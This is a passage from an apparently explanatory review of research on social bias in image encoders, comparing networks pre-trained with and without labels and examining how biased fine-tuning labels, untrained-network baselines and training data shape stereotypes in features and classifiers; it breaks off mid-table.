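The tests for age, Asian Americans, Native Americans, race, religion, disability and sexuality showed no significant bias in either network. Steed and Caliskan think the samples were too small, since each had fewer than ten pictures per group. That is a plausible explanation for some of the seven results, but the weapon tests reached significance with only six pictures per group, and the effects for sexuality were close to zero.

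The result of a race bias test can depend heavily on the choice of pictures. With six pictures per group, iGPT's effect size was −0.62, which would mean that African Americans were closer to pleasant images, but the result was not significant. Steed and Caliskan collected 40 pictures per group, with equal numbers of women and men, for another set of tests. With these pictures and the same network, the effect size was 1.16 in the opposite direction, with a p-value below 0.001.

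### Eleven ways to train on the same images

The experiment did not include a supervised counterpart to either of these networks, so researchers could not tell from the results whether labels would have made the associations stronger or weaker. Sirotkin and colleagues compared 11 self-supervised networks with one trained on ImageNet's labels. All twelve used the ResNet-50 architecture and had learned from the same images. The team ran 39 association tests on each, mostly with Steed and Caliskan's material, and looked mainly at the features from the last layer before classification, which developers commonly reuse.

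The contrastive networks showed between 8 and 12 associations in 39 tests at a p-value below 0.01, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. A clustering network called ODC showed two, and a network trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) showed none.

The supervised network was closer to the contrastive group, but two contrastive methods, MoCo and BYOL, produced more associations than it did. Removing the labels could therefore raise or lower the number of stereotypes, depending on what replaced them. This is the most direct evidence that learning features from images alone does not always make them less biased.

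Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive training gives similar features to pictures that look alike, even when the likeness is accidental, and that training a network to predict rotations encourages this less. The evidence for a difference between the families of methods is not very strong, however. Their comparison of five contrastive networks with five others gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One of the non-contrastive networks, trained to predict where one patch of an image lies relative to another, had about as many associations as the most biased contrastive networks. The counts also overstate the independent evidence, because many of the 39 tests reuse the same pictures of people in different combinations.

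Accuracy does not account for the differences. The patch-location network was one of the least accurate on ImageNet, at 49.3%, and the rotation network reached only 55.0%, yet one had many associations and the other had none.

### Associations in networks that have learned nothing

The most serious problem with the test is that it detected many stereotypes in networks that had never been trained and so could not have learned any. Sirotkin and colleagues found this in the same experiment, when they ran the test on ResNet-50 networks with random weights as a baseline.

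Sirotkin and colleagues took 13 associations that had appeared in untrained networks and suspected that simple properties of the test pictures were responsible for them. They repeated the tests with the pixels scrambled in some of the pictures. In the weapon test, for example, they scrambled the weapons and tools but not the people. Scrambling destroys shapes and most textures and keeps only the mix of light, dark and coloured pixels. Eleven of the 13 associations survived. A picture of a sunrise tends to be brighter than one of a morgue, and a picture of light skin is brighter than one of dark skin, so even an untrained network may give the two bright pictures similar features.

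Brightness could explain some of the earlier findings too. The skin-tone association was strong in iGPT, which predicts the value of every pixel, and absent in SimCLRv2, which learns to ignore changes of colour. Brinkmann and colleagues later found the same pattern in six self-supervised vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches or pixels. Skin-tone effects were between 0.96 and 1.31 in the three that learned by reconstructing or predicting parts of images, and between −1.09 and −0.11 in the three that learned by matching altered copies of an image. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that reconstruction makes networks more biased, but on this test it may just make them more sensitive to brightness.

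The objection does not account for all the evidence. Every network in Sirotkin and colleagues' comparison processed the same test pictures, so the pictures alone cannot explain why one showed no associations in its last layer and another showed twelve. The differences between layers also suggest that training matters. In an early layer, which responds to simple features such as colours and edges, four of five associations were common to all the networks and concerned race. The networks diverged only in the later layers, which respond to more complex content. Brightness also seems less likely to explain an association between men and offices. To separate what a network has learned from what is in the test pictures, researchers need to report results for both the trained network and an untrained one of the same design.

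### Do the training images cause the associations?

If networks learn stereotypes from what appears together in their training images, changing the images should change the stereotypes. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by training two transformers from scratch, first on ImageNet and then on ImageNet plus their gender-swapped images, so that a picture of a man in an office might appear alongside a version with a woman in his place.

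When the networks were trained on the edited pictures, the gender bias of MoCo, a contrastive network, fell from 1.25 to 1.04, while that of MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Neither result fits the simple account that a network copies the frequencies in its training set. But the edited pictures were probably imperfect, since MAE's accuracy on a standard recognition test dropped from 82.9% to 71.2% when it was trained on them. Also, the editing software could alter only people whose gender its captions mentioned.

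All six transformers placed women closer to family and men closer to careers, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 1.41, and all placed Arab-Muslims closer than other people to unpleasant images. Brinkmann and colleagues reasonably see such shared associations as the most likely to come from the data. Other associations reversed from one model to another. In a test of whether European Americans were closer than Native Americans to pleasant images, the effect size was 0.84 for DINO and −1.15 for MAE, although both models were trained on the full ImageNet.

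Brinkmann and colleagues infer that the training method helps determine which biases a network learns, and even their direction. A less interesting explanation is that the test may not work well on some of these networks. Steed and Caliskan included flowers and insects as a check, because nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant and the association ought to appear wherever the test works. The effect was reversed in MAE (−1.15) and BEiT (−1.02), two networks that fill in hidden patches. A network that places insects closer to sunsets and flowers closer to morgues is probably responding to something other than pleasantness. If so, its results for social groups are hard to interpret.

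Newer studies have also found the gender–career association. *Social Bias in Vision Transformers* (Tsurumi and Beretta, 2025) applied the test to ten transformers with different designs and training methods, and reported that the association persisted. It also found that contrastive training made stereotypes in the features worse, as Sirotkin and colleagues had found for an older type of network.

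*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers 131 CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions. It finds that the choice of training set best predicted bias, while architecture made little difference. Captions are human descriptions, so this result cannot show what models learn from images alone. The same limitation applies to *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), which extends the test to generated videos. The more men worked in an occupation, the more strongly Sora's videos of it were associated with men, with a correlation of 0.93.

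### From associations to a classifier's mistakes

An association in the features does not necessarily cause errors. A link between men and offices is irrelevant to a classifier that detects tumours, and even a classifier of occupations may learn to give it little weight. To show harm, a researcher has to build a classifier on the features and compare its errors between groups.

Sirotkin and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether bias in a network's features affects classification. SimCLR's features had a stronger gender–career association than those of ODC, the clustering network, so the team expected SimCLR to do worse at recognising women in professional settings. They trained a linear probe on each network's features to label photographs of people as professional, family, couple or friends, then tested the probes on 400 pictures in which they had recorded people's gender by hand.

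| Photographs | ODC, accuracy | SimCLR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, men only | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| Professional, women only | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Family, men only | 46.9% | 56.3% |
| Family, women only | 50.0% | 37.5% |

SimCLR did better than ODC on professional men and worse on professional women, and Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that the association had carried over into the classifier. The evidence for this is thin. The scores for professional women, 81.8% and 72.7%, match nine and eight correct answers out of 11, so the difference may be a single photograph. The results for family photographs also count against this conclusion. A network that links women with family should find it easier to recognise women in these photographs, but SimCLR did worse on them than ODC, again apparently with very few pictures.

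Larger studies of CLIP have produced conflicting results. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured the biases of 29 CLIP models in several ways, then trained each model to answer questions about images or write captions for them. They calculated 28 correlations between a model's bias before and after this training and found no consistent pattern. Features from different models became more alike during the training, which may have removed the differences between them.

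Ramos and colleagues also found that a bias score depends heavily on the pictures used to calculate it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures containing guitars. A poor measure of bias before training would weaken any correlation with bias afterwards, even if biases did carry over.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that biases do carry over from features to results in CLIP-style models used without further training, though it does not claim to have fully established the cause. It compares associations in the features with the results when the same models match pictures to text. This is compatible with Ramos and colleagues' finding, because the CLIP-style models used their biased features directly, whereas further training had changed the features in Ramos and colleagues' models. The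 associations are therefore a greater concern for developers who use an encoder unchanged than for those who retrain it, although fine-tuning can also preserve associations or add new ones.

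## The case that the labelled fine-tuning stage decides

A classifier needs labelled examples before it can assign images to categories, whatever its encoder has already learned. Some researchers therefore expect fine-tuning to determine how biased the classifier will be. The classifier can learn bias from its fine-tuning labels whichever encoder it uses, and if fine-tuning changes the encoder enough, little of what it learned in pre-training may remain. If these researchers are right, removing labels from pre-training will have little effect on the classifier's bias.

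### How biased labels return

Suppose a team fine-tunes a classifier to detect a disease, using images of 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. Half the people in each group are sick. The annotators mislabel 75 of the 250 sick people in group B (30%) as healthy, at random. All the other labels, including every label in group A, are correct. Suppose too that the encoder's features separate sick people from healthy people perfectly.

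The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is "sick". If it cannot tell certain images apart, it has to give them all the same score $s$. When a share $q$ of those images has the label "sick", the average cross-entropy loss on them is

$$L(s) = -q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest when $s = q$. For $q = 0.7$, a score of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61, and a more confident score of 0.9 gives 0.76.

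If the features also show which group a person belongs to, the classifier learns to score sick people 1.0 in group A and 0.7 in group B. If the features do not show the group, all 500 sick people look alike to the classifier, and they all score 0.85 because 425 of them are labelled "sick". The table shows the results at two cut-offs, and how they change if the annotators miss 60% of the sick people in group B.

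| Sick people missed in B | Group visible in features | Score, sick in A | Score, sick in B | Detected at cut-off 0.5 | Detected at cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 1.0 | 0.7 | A and B | A only |
| 30% | No | 0.85 | 0.85 | A and B | A and B |
| 60% | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | A only | A only |
| 60% | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | A and B | Neither |

If annotators miss 30% of the sick people in group B, nobody would notice the bias at a cut-off of 0.5, because the classifier still detects every sick person. At 0.8 it detects every sick person in group A and none in group B. If annotators miss 60%, the classifier rejects all of B's sick people even at 0.5, including the 100 who were labelled correctly. Group B does better when the features do not show which group a person belongs to, because A's correct labels then make up for some of B's wrong ones. However, a high cut-off can then miss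 the sick people in both groups.

Annotators rarely make mistakes at random, and they are more likely to miss faint signs of disease than obvious ones. Suppose that 30% of the sick people in each group are mild cases, and that the annotators miss exactly these in group B. If the features encode both severity and group, the classifier can learn to give B's mild cases a score of 0 and its severe cases a score of 1. It then misses 30% of the sick people in group B at any cut-off. If the features encode severity but not group, the mild cases in both groups score 0.5, since half of them are labelled sick and half healthy.

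These results hold however the developers trained the encoder, as long as its features contain the same information, and they hold even if the encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning. A linear probe, which is a single layer on top of the frozen encoder, adds up evidence from the features and converts the total into a probability. Suppose it starts at −10, adds 20 for signs of disease and subtracts 9.15 for signs of group B. A sick person in group A gets a total of 10, which converts to a probability of almost 1. A sick person in group B gets 0.85, which converts to 0.70, and healthy people in both groups stay close to 0. The probe can therefore reproduce the annotators' bias even when the encoder was trained without labels.

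### Biased labels in real images

Real features often give only partial information about a person's group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, cover this case with a standard rule of probability:

$$P_{tr}(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P_{tr}(y \mid x, a)\, P_{tr}(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the label and $a$ the group, and $tr$ marks probabilities in the training data. The classifier's score is the average of the scores it would give in each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If a sick person's image has an 80% chance of coming from group B, and annotators missed 30% of B's cases and none of the other group's, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.76. If they missed 60% of B's cases, the score is 0.52, and it falls below 0.5 when the image is more than 83% likely to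 come from group B.

The experiment that Jones and Glocker later described comes from this paper, in which the team relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. By the reasoning above, clear cases in that group should still have scored about 0.75 and passed a cut-off of 0.5, yet accuracy fell where networks could easily recognise the group. Ambiguous images are a likely reason. An image that would have scored 0.6 with correct labels scores 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, when a quarter of the positive labels are missing. The mislabelling would then first harm patients whose disease was hard to see.

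To check whether the networks had learned to recognise the groups, Jones and colleagues also froze each trained network and trained a new last layer to predict sex, age, race or skin type. Networks trained on the biased labels encoded more information about group membership when the images contained more of it. This relationship was not significant for networks trained on the original labels. So biased labels seem to make a network more likely to use group membership, which it might otherwise ignore.

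The amount of demographic information in medical images varies widely. A network could predict sex with an AUC of 0.64 from retinal photographs and 0.72 from skin photographs. For chest X-rays, the AUC was at least 0.92 for age, 0.94 for race and 0.98 for sex. By this measure, chest X-ray classifiers are among the most exposed to biased fine-tuning labels.

The mammogram experiment by Stanley and colleagues fits the worked example in two further ways. First, when they mislabelled some of the dense images from GE scanners, the network's detection rate for dense GE images fell from 91.4% to 78.0%, and its false positive rate for GE images fell from 17.0% to 8.7%. Both rates should fall if the network has lowered its scores for the whole group. Second, when the errors affected a random third of the images, which the network could not tell apart from the rest, and the team also set the cut-off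 on faulty labels, detection dropped by about nine points in all three thirds. This resembles the cases in the table where a shared score puts both groups at risk.

Fine-tuning can also make groups easier to tell apart. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, researchers fine-tuned networks with a pre-trained encoder to outline faces. They left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank a growing share of the women's. As that share rose from none to all, the distance between the average features of women and men grew from 7.54 to 19.04.

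The errors grew unevenly with the share of bad labels. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the network's accuracy, measured against the correct outlines, was 5.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap was 17.0 points when three quarters were too small and 21.0 when all were. The worked example would lead one to expect the jump between half and three quarters, because once most of the labels for the edge of a woman's face are wrong, the network fits its training data best by leaving the edge out.

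These experiments show that biased task labels can bias a classifier, but none of them compared encoders pre-trained with and without labels. An encoder that starts with less bias might therefore still have less after fine-tuning.

### Starting from a fairer model

Steed, Panda and colleagues, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this possibility on language models. Reducing the models' biases before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks did little to reduce discriminatory behaviour afterwards. The bias in the fine-tuning data was a better predictor of that behaviour. However, Ramos and colleagues point out that when Steed's team altered the bias in the fine-tuning data, the change affected only models without pre-training. That result counts against the idea that fine-tuning decides everything.

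*Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency* (2024) reports a small experiment on a table of people's characteristics and incomes. The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a method designed to make it fair, both on 60% of the data. They then fine-tuned each network on the remaining 40%, and both came out biased. The experiment used small networks and no images.

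Ramos and colleagues' study of CLIP models comes closer to image classifiers. They fine-tuned ten models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and found no consistent link between bias before and after. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level. The strongest of their 28 correlations was 0.61 (p = 0.06), so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

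The models' features did become more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994 on a scale where 1 means identical. But Ramos and colleagues froze both the CLIP encoder and the language model. They trained only a small two-layer network to translate the encoder's features for the language model, so all ten had to fit the same language model. An ordinary image classifier has no such fixed target, and its features may not converge as much.

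### Gender associations before and after fine-tuning

Ranjit and colleagues compared networks pre-trained with and without labels, and followed both through fine-tuning. They used the association test that Steed and Caliskan adapted for images. In one version, a positive effect size means men are closer to cars, and women to fashion accessories, in the network's features. The team fine-tuned six networks to recognise objects in Open Images, a collection of over nine million photographs, and separately in COCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes.

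Three of the networks can be compared fairly because they share the ResNet-50 design and were trained on the same 1,000-category subset of ImageNet. One was trained with the labels and two without, using the contrastive methods SimCLR and MoCo. Before fine-tuning on Open Images, the car–man association was 0.107 in the supervised network, 0.129 in SimCLR and 0.446 in MoCo, and only MoCo's was statistically significant. After fine-tuning, all three associations were significant and much closer together, at 0.372 in the supervised network, 0.329 in SimCLR and 0.427 in MoCo.

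The association with surfboards changed in the opposite direction. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.095 in the supervised network, 0.146 in SimCLR and 0.442 in MoCo. Afterwards, it was slightly negative in all three. Fine-tuning on the same data strengthened one stereotype and removed another, whether or not the network had used labels in pre-training. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can outweigh pre-training, at least for these associations.

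Ranjit and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once on Open Images, so a difference as small as that between 0.329 and 0.427 may be due to chance. They also tested the networks' features rather than their classification errors. The new association between cars and men need not come from annotation bias, since accurate labels could also produce it if Open Images contains more men than women with cars.

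The claim that supervised networks trained on large collections keep more of their original biases rests on a transfer score. This score is the correlation between a network's rankings of pairs of image sets by similarity before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the order did not change, and a score near 0 means the old order does not predict the new one.

| Network | Pre-training | Car–man before | Car–man after | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images |
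|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet subset, labels | 0.107 | 0.372 | 0.867 | 0.545 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet subset, no labels | 0.129 | 0.329 | 0.817 | 0.671 |
| MoCo | ImageNet subset, no labels | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.266 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet subset, labels | 0.193 | 0.334 | 0.067 | 0.343 |
| BiT | Full ImageNet, labels | 0.519 | 0.996 | 0.800 | 0.748 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 0.961 | 0.763 | 0.867 | 0.650 |

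The self-supervised networks did not consistently score lower than the supervised ones. SimCLR kept its order about as well as the supervised ResNet-50 on COCO and better on Open Images. MoCo kept much less of its order, but so did ResNet-18, a smaller supervised network, which had the lowest score on COCO. Ranjit and colleagues concede that the self-supervised advantage is not "a guarantee", because SimCLR transferred some of its associations. These figures show little sign of a self-supervised advantage beyond MoCo.

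Even MoCo's low scores may have another cause, its learning rate, which controls how far a network's weights move at each step of training. For COCO, the team set the rate to 0.1 for MoCo and ResNet-18, and to between 0.001 and 0.01 for the other four. The two networks with the highest rate were also the two that lost their original order. For Open Images, MoCo again had a rate of 0.1, while the others had 0.01 or less, and it again had the lowest score. ResNet-18 also scored low there with a rate of 0.001, so the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, but the difference in rates still undermines the comparison between MoCo and the rest.

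The transfer score also doesn't measure the size of an association. BiT's associations stayed in mostly the same order on Open Images, but its car–man association nearly doubled. A developer who cares about stereotypes would need to know both the order and the size.

### When fine-tuning overwrites inherited bias

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied how much labelled data it takes to remove a bias that came from pre-training. They made an encoder as biased as they could by training a network to tell women from men in CelebA's celebrity photographs. For comparison, they trained three other networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of the four networks to recognise each of 11 other attributes from 1,024 images.

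They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. For seven attributes, the network that had learned gender was no more biased than the most biased of the other three. For the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased than all three. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender.

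More labelled images weakened the effect. The encoder stopped making a difference at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. When data were scarce, a network trained from scratch was fairer than either pre-trained encoder, but much less accurate. The encoder's fading effect strongly supports the view that fine-tuning determines bias, because even an extreme case, an encoder trained only to recognise gender, lost its effect with enough labels. However, many specialised tasks have fewer than 4,096 labelled images, and developers turn to pre-trained encoders mainly when labels are scarce.

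Wang and Russakovsky also found an exception. On a version of COCO in which the objects strongly predicted gender, the difference between a gender-trained encoder and a control grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suggest that the data were so skewed that relying on gender still helped the network. More data overwrites an inherited shortcut only if the shortcut predicts the labels in that data poorly.

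They next tried to remove bias by changing which images went into the fine-tuning set. They used encoders that developers actually download, including a supervised ImageNet network, SimCLR and MoCo. For the eye bags attribute, they arranged the data so that only 20% of the people who had it were women. MoCo was the most accurate of the encoders but also the most biased, so pre-training without labels did not protect it. The table shows the results of raising the share of women in the fine-tuning set but not in the test set.

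| Share of women among people with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

A modest change cut the gap by about 40% without lowering the AUC. Giving more weight to existing images of women achieved part of the same benefit. At 30%, the gap fell from 45 to 34 points and the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.886.

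The COCO results were similar, though the biases were much smaller. The team fine-tuned encoders to recognise chairs, using 5,000 images in which 20% of the people pictured with a chair were women. An encoder that had learned to recognise places reached an AUC of 0.84 with a gap of 2.4 points. MoCo had a smaller gap, 1.5 points, but a lower AUC, 0.81. Raising the share of women to 40% cut the places encoder's gap to 0.2 points without changing its AUC, so improving the fine-tuning data helped more than switching to the less biased encoder.

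Another test concerned household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on just 128 images, about 13 from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions. An encoder pre-trained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street objects, and one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection, recognised 13.1%. When the team doubled the Dollar Street share to about 26 images, the ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%. All three scores are poor, especially since a prediction counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five guesses, but the extra 13 or so Dollar Street images improved accuracy more than pre-training on GeoDE did.

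Fine-tuning did not always make up for gaps in pre-training so easily. In a test with faces, Wang and Russakovsky pre-trained one encoder on one form of a category, such as blond hair, and another on a second form, such as brown hair. They then fine-tuned both to recognise the two forms as one category. With 128 fine-tuning images, the encoder pre-trained on the first form had an AUC on the second form that was on average 0.124 lower than the other encoder's. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036. Raising the share of positive fine-tuning images that showed the second form from 10% to 30% closed the difference for eight of 12 pairs of attributes with 1,024 images, and for six with 128.

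### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, reached a less comforting conclusion. They explain with a simple linear classifier why a bias might survive. The classifier multiplies each feature in $x$ by a weight in $w$ and converts the sum into a probability with the function $\sigma$. For one labelled image, the slope of its loss is

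$$\nabla \ell_w(x, y) = (\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\, x,$$

and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Because the whole expression is multiplied by $x$, a feature whose value is zero leaves its weight unchanged.

A linear classifier might learn to treat a breathing tube as a sign of lung disease and give it a weight of 2. A hospital then fine-tunes the classifier on X-rays of outpatients, none of whom has a tube. The tube feature is zero in every image, so its weight stays at 2 however many images the hospital uses. When a patient with a tube arrives, the classifier still treats the tube as a sign of disease. Deep networks are more complicated, because changing one layer alters the features that reach the next, but the example shows why clean fine-tuning data may not be enough. The data have to include images with the feature, and the feature must not predict the label.

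Salman and colleagues tested this in deep networks by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and pre-training a supervised network on them. They fine-tuned it on other datasets without yellow squares, then pasted the square onto test images and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. The square still caused errors when they froze the encoder, and caused fewer when they fine-tuned every layer. It affected several other network designs less when they fine-tuned every layer. Putting the square on fine-tuning images from all categories removed the bias, but only when they fine-tuned the whole network.

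More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. Networks pre-trained on images where dogs mostly appeared with people remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on cats and dogs alone. Ordinary ImageNet networks, with no planted bias, still had associations with tennis balls, hats and chain-link fences after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, none of which is a ball, hat or fence. When Salman and colleagues overlaid a chain-link pattern on the test pictures, the fine-tuned networks' predictions shifted towards one category. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

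The results on faces conflict most directly with those of Wang and Russakovsky. Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network to distinguish young from old faces in CelebA, using 10,000 images in which 80% of the young people were women and 80% of the old people were men. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new faces with equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men. The network still relied on gender more than one pre-trained on balanced data, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

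Wang and Russakovsky think the disagreement probably arises because Salman and colleagues froze layers, but that cannot explain the result on faces, which also appeared without freezing. A more likely reason is that Salman and colleagues used the same task in both stages. Their network could already predict age before fine-tuning, partly from gender, so fine-tuning put little pressure on it to relearn the task. Wang and Russakovsky's network was first trained to predict gender, so it had to learn a new task during fine-tuning.

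If so, self-supervised encoders may be easier to correct than this experiment suggests, because they have never learned the task. All the encoders that Salman and colleagues tested were trained on labels, so this remains open. But their linear example does not depend on where the weights came from, and a bias learned from unlabelled images could survive in the same way if the fine-tuning images never contradict it.

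### Balanced data with wrong labels

Wang and Russakovsky changed which images a network learned from, but took the labels as correct. Their method can still help with some kinds of annotation bias. In the worked example where 30% of the sick people in group B are missed, group B has 175 people labelled "sick" and 325 labelled "healthy", while group A has 250 of each. A team that noticed this could weight B's images so that the two labels counted equally, with each "sick" label counting as 1.43 images and each "healthy" label as 0.77. The score for sick people in group B would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, just above the cut-off of 0.8. With 60% missed, it would rise from 0.40 to 0.73, which is still below the cut-off.

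This works because the annotators missed people at random, so every sick person in group B looks like someone correctly labelled "sick". It does not help when the annotators missed all of group B's mild cases. If the features show severity and group, no image that looks like those cases is labelled "sick", so their score stays at 0 whatever the weights.

Balancing also assumes that the disease is equally common in both groups. If the labels were right and the disease really were less common in group B, the same weights would raise the scores of ambiguous images from that group and cause false alarms. A team cannot tell which situation it is in from the label counts alone. Chen and Joo could correct their smile labels because they had a measure of facial movement that did not depend on the annotators. Without a similar measure, a team would need people unlikely to make the same mistakes to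 relabel a sample of images from both groups.

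## Whether the missing labels or the different images explain the gains

The best-known evidence that self-supervised models are fairer comes from SEER, a group of encoders that Meta trained without labels on a billion Instagram pictures. Goyal and colleagues, in the study that Queiroz and colleagues rely on, called SEER "more fair, less biased and less harmful" than encoders trained on ImageNet. But SEER was also trained on different pictures and hundreds of times as many of them, and its largest version was a much bigger network. Any of these differences could explain the results. The same problem arises in medicine, where encoders trained without labels often learn from medical images instead of everyday ones.

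### SEER and the encoders it was up against

Goyal and colleagues randomly sampled public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union without filtering them. In a sample of 10 million, they found pictures from 192 countries, and more of women than of men. ImageNet's pictures, by contrast, mostly show objects and come largely from Western countries.

SEER was trained with SwAV, a clustering method. SwAV cuts several crops from a picture, compares each crop's features with 16,000 reference points that the network learns during training, and trains the network to predict one crop's closest reference points from another crop of the same picture.

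The study compares four encoders. One learned from ImageNet's 1,000-category subset with labels, and another learned from the same pictures without labels, using SwAV. The smaller SEER has the same design as these two, with about 700 million parameters, and the larger SEER has ten billion. The supervised and SwAV encoders differ only in whether they used labels, the SwAV encoder and the smaller SEER differ in the pictures they learned from, and the two SEER encoders differ in size.

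The steps do not fully separate the effect of removing labels from the effect of changing the images. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues designed the three tests below and ran them on a wider range of models in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). They point out that SwAV's settings had been tuned for ImageNet and SEER's for random internet pictures. They also tested only one training run of each model, so they could not tell how much the results would vary by chance.

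### Matching faces by gender

For the gender test, the researchers used 2,982 faces from Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants who stated their own age and gender. They matched each face to the one with the most similar features in UTK-Faces, a separate collection of 24,108 photographs, and checked whether the two people had the same gender. The test needs no fine-tuning, so it measures the encoder's features directly.

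| Encoder | Pre-training images | Women matched correctly | Men matched correctly | Gap | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet subset | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 points | 58.2% |
| SwAV | ImageNet subset | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 points | 50.3% |
| SEER, 700 million parameters | Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 points | 78.2% |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | Instagram | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 points | 90.3% |

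Removing the labels widened the gap. SwAV matched darker-skinned women with another woman only 50.3% of the time, slightly better than picking a face at random from UTK-Faces, where 47.8% of the faces are women's. The improvement came entirely from the last two steps, the Instagram pictures and the bigger network.

In the companion study, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues found that removing labels had the opposite effect. They counted how many of the ten most similar faces had the right gender, instead of looking only at the closest one. By that measure, the gap was 25 points for the supervised encoder and 20 for SwAV. It is not clear why the two studies disagree, but together they give no good reason to think removing the labels helped or hurt.

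Small differences like these are hard to trust when they come from single training runs. In the CelebA experiment from *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, the equalized-odds gap more than doubled between the 49th and 75th passes through the data, while accuracy barely changed. Two encoders can therefore differ in fairness for reasons unrelated to labels.

The effect of the pictures is much larger and appears in both studies. The companion study also tested an encoder trained to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Hashtags are a kind of human label, yet this encoder's gap was only 11 points. SEER did better still, with about 95% of matches correct for men and for lighter-skinned women, though darker-skinned women were 10 points behind.

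Instagram seems to have mattered because it supplied more pictures. When the researchers trained SEER on only a million of them, about as many as in the ImageNet subset, it matched faces about as well as SwAV had. It did much better with 32 million, and increasing the number to a billion added little. However, nobody tried 32 million ImageNet-style pictures, which might not have helped as much. Larger networks helped when trained on a billion pictures, but with a million, the smallest network, a ResNet-50, tended to do best.

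It is also debatable whether a high score on this test is good. It means the features reliably distinguish women from men. That helps an image search work equally well for both, but it could also make a classifier more susceptible to biased fine-tuning labels, as Jones and colleagues' medical experiments suggest.

### Animal labels on people's faces

The second test measures insulting mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned every encoder on the same labelled pictures from the full ImageNet, ran the resulting classifiers on the Casual Conversations faces, and recorded any of the top five labels that had a probability of at least 0.1. They counted animal names such as "ape" and "swine" as non-human labels, "prison" as a crime label, and only "face" and "people" as human labels.

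Here, removing the labels from pre-training did help. The supervised encoder produced a non-human label for 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and about 2% of every other group. SwAV, with the same images and fine-tuning, did so for 0.2% of lighter-skinned women and at most 0.3% of any other group. Crime labels also became rarer, falling from 1.2% to 0.1% for darker-skinned women.

ImageNet's list of categories may explain the gains. Its usual subset has many kinds of animal but only three kinds of person, so supervised pre-training teaches an encoder to tell dogs apart but hardly at all to recognise a face. The annotation bias would then come from badly chosen categories rather than wrong labels. Neither study tested this explanation, but one result in Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues fits it. Larger supervised networks, which can fit the ImageNet categories more closely, tended to produce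 more harmful labels. With a ResNet-50, supervised pre-training was much more competitive with self-supervised pre-training, so developers who use small networks may gain less from dropping the labels.

The Instagram pictures gave no further advantage on harmful labels. At the same network size, SEER's rate of non-human labels was 0.6% for lighter-skinned women, slightly above SwAV's. On a second test set, 43,523 pictures of people cropped from everyday scenes in OpenImages, the encoders trained on Instagram were among the worst, whether they were trained with hashtags or without labels. SwAV trained on ImageNet did best, followed by the supervised encoder. These results are some evidence against the view that Instagram's variety makes a model less harmful.

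The change in correct labels was less welcome. *DINOv2*, Meta's 2023 report on a later self-supervised encoder, helps explain this because it repeats the test with a frozen encoder. *DINOv2* trained only a linear classifier, on 619 ImageNet categories, for both SEER and the new model. The table shows how often each classifier labeled a face as human.

| Encoder | Part trained in fine-tuning | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
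|---|---|---|---|---|---|
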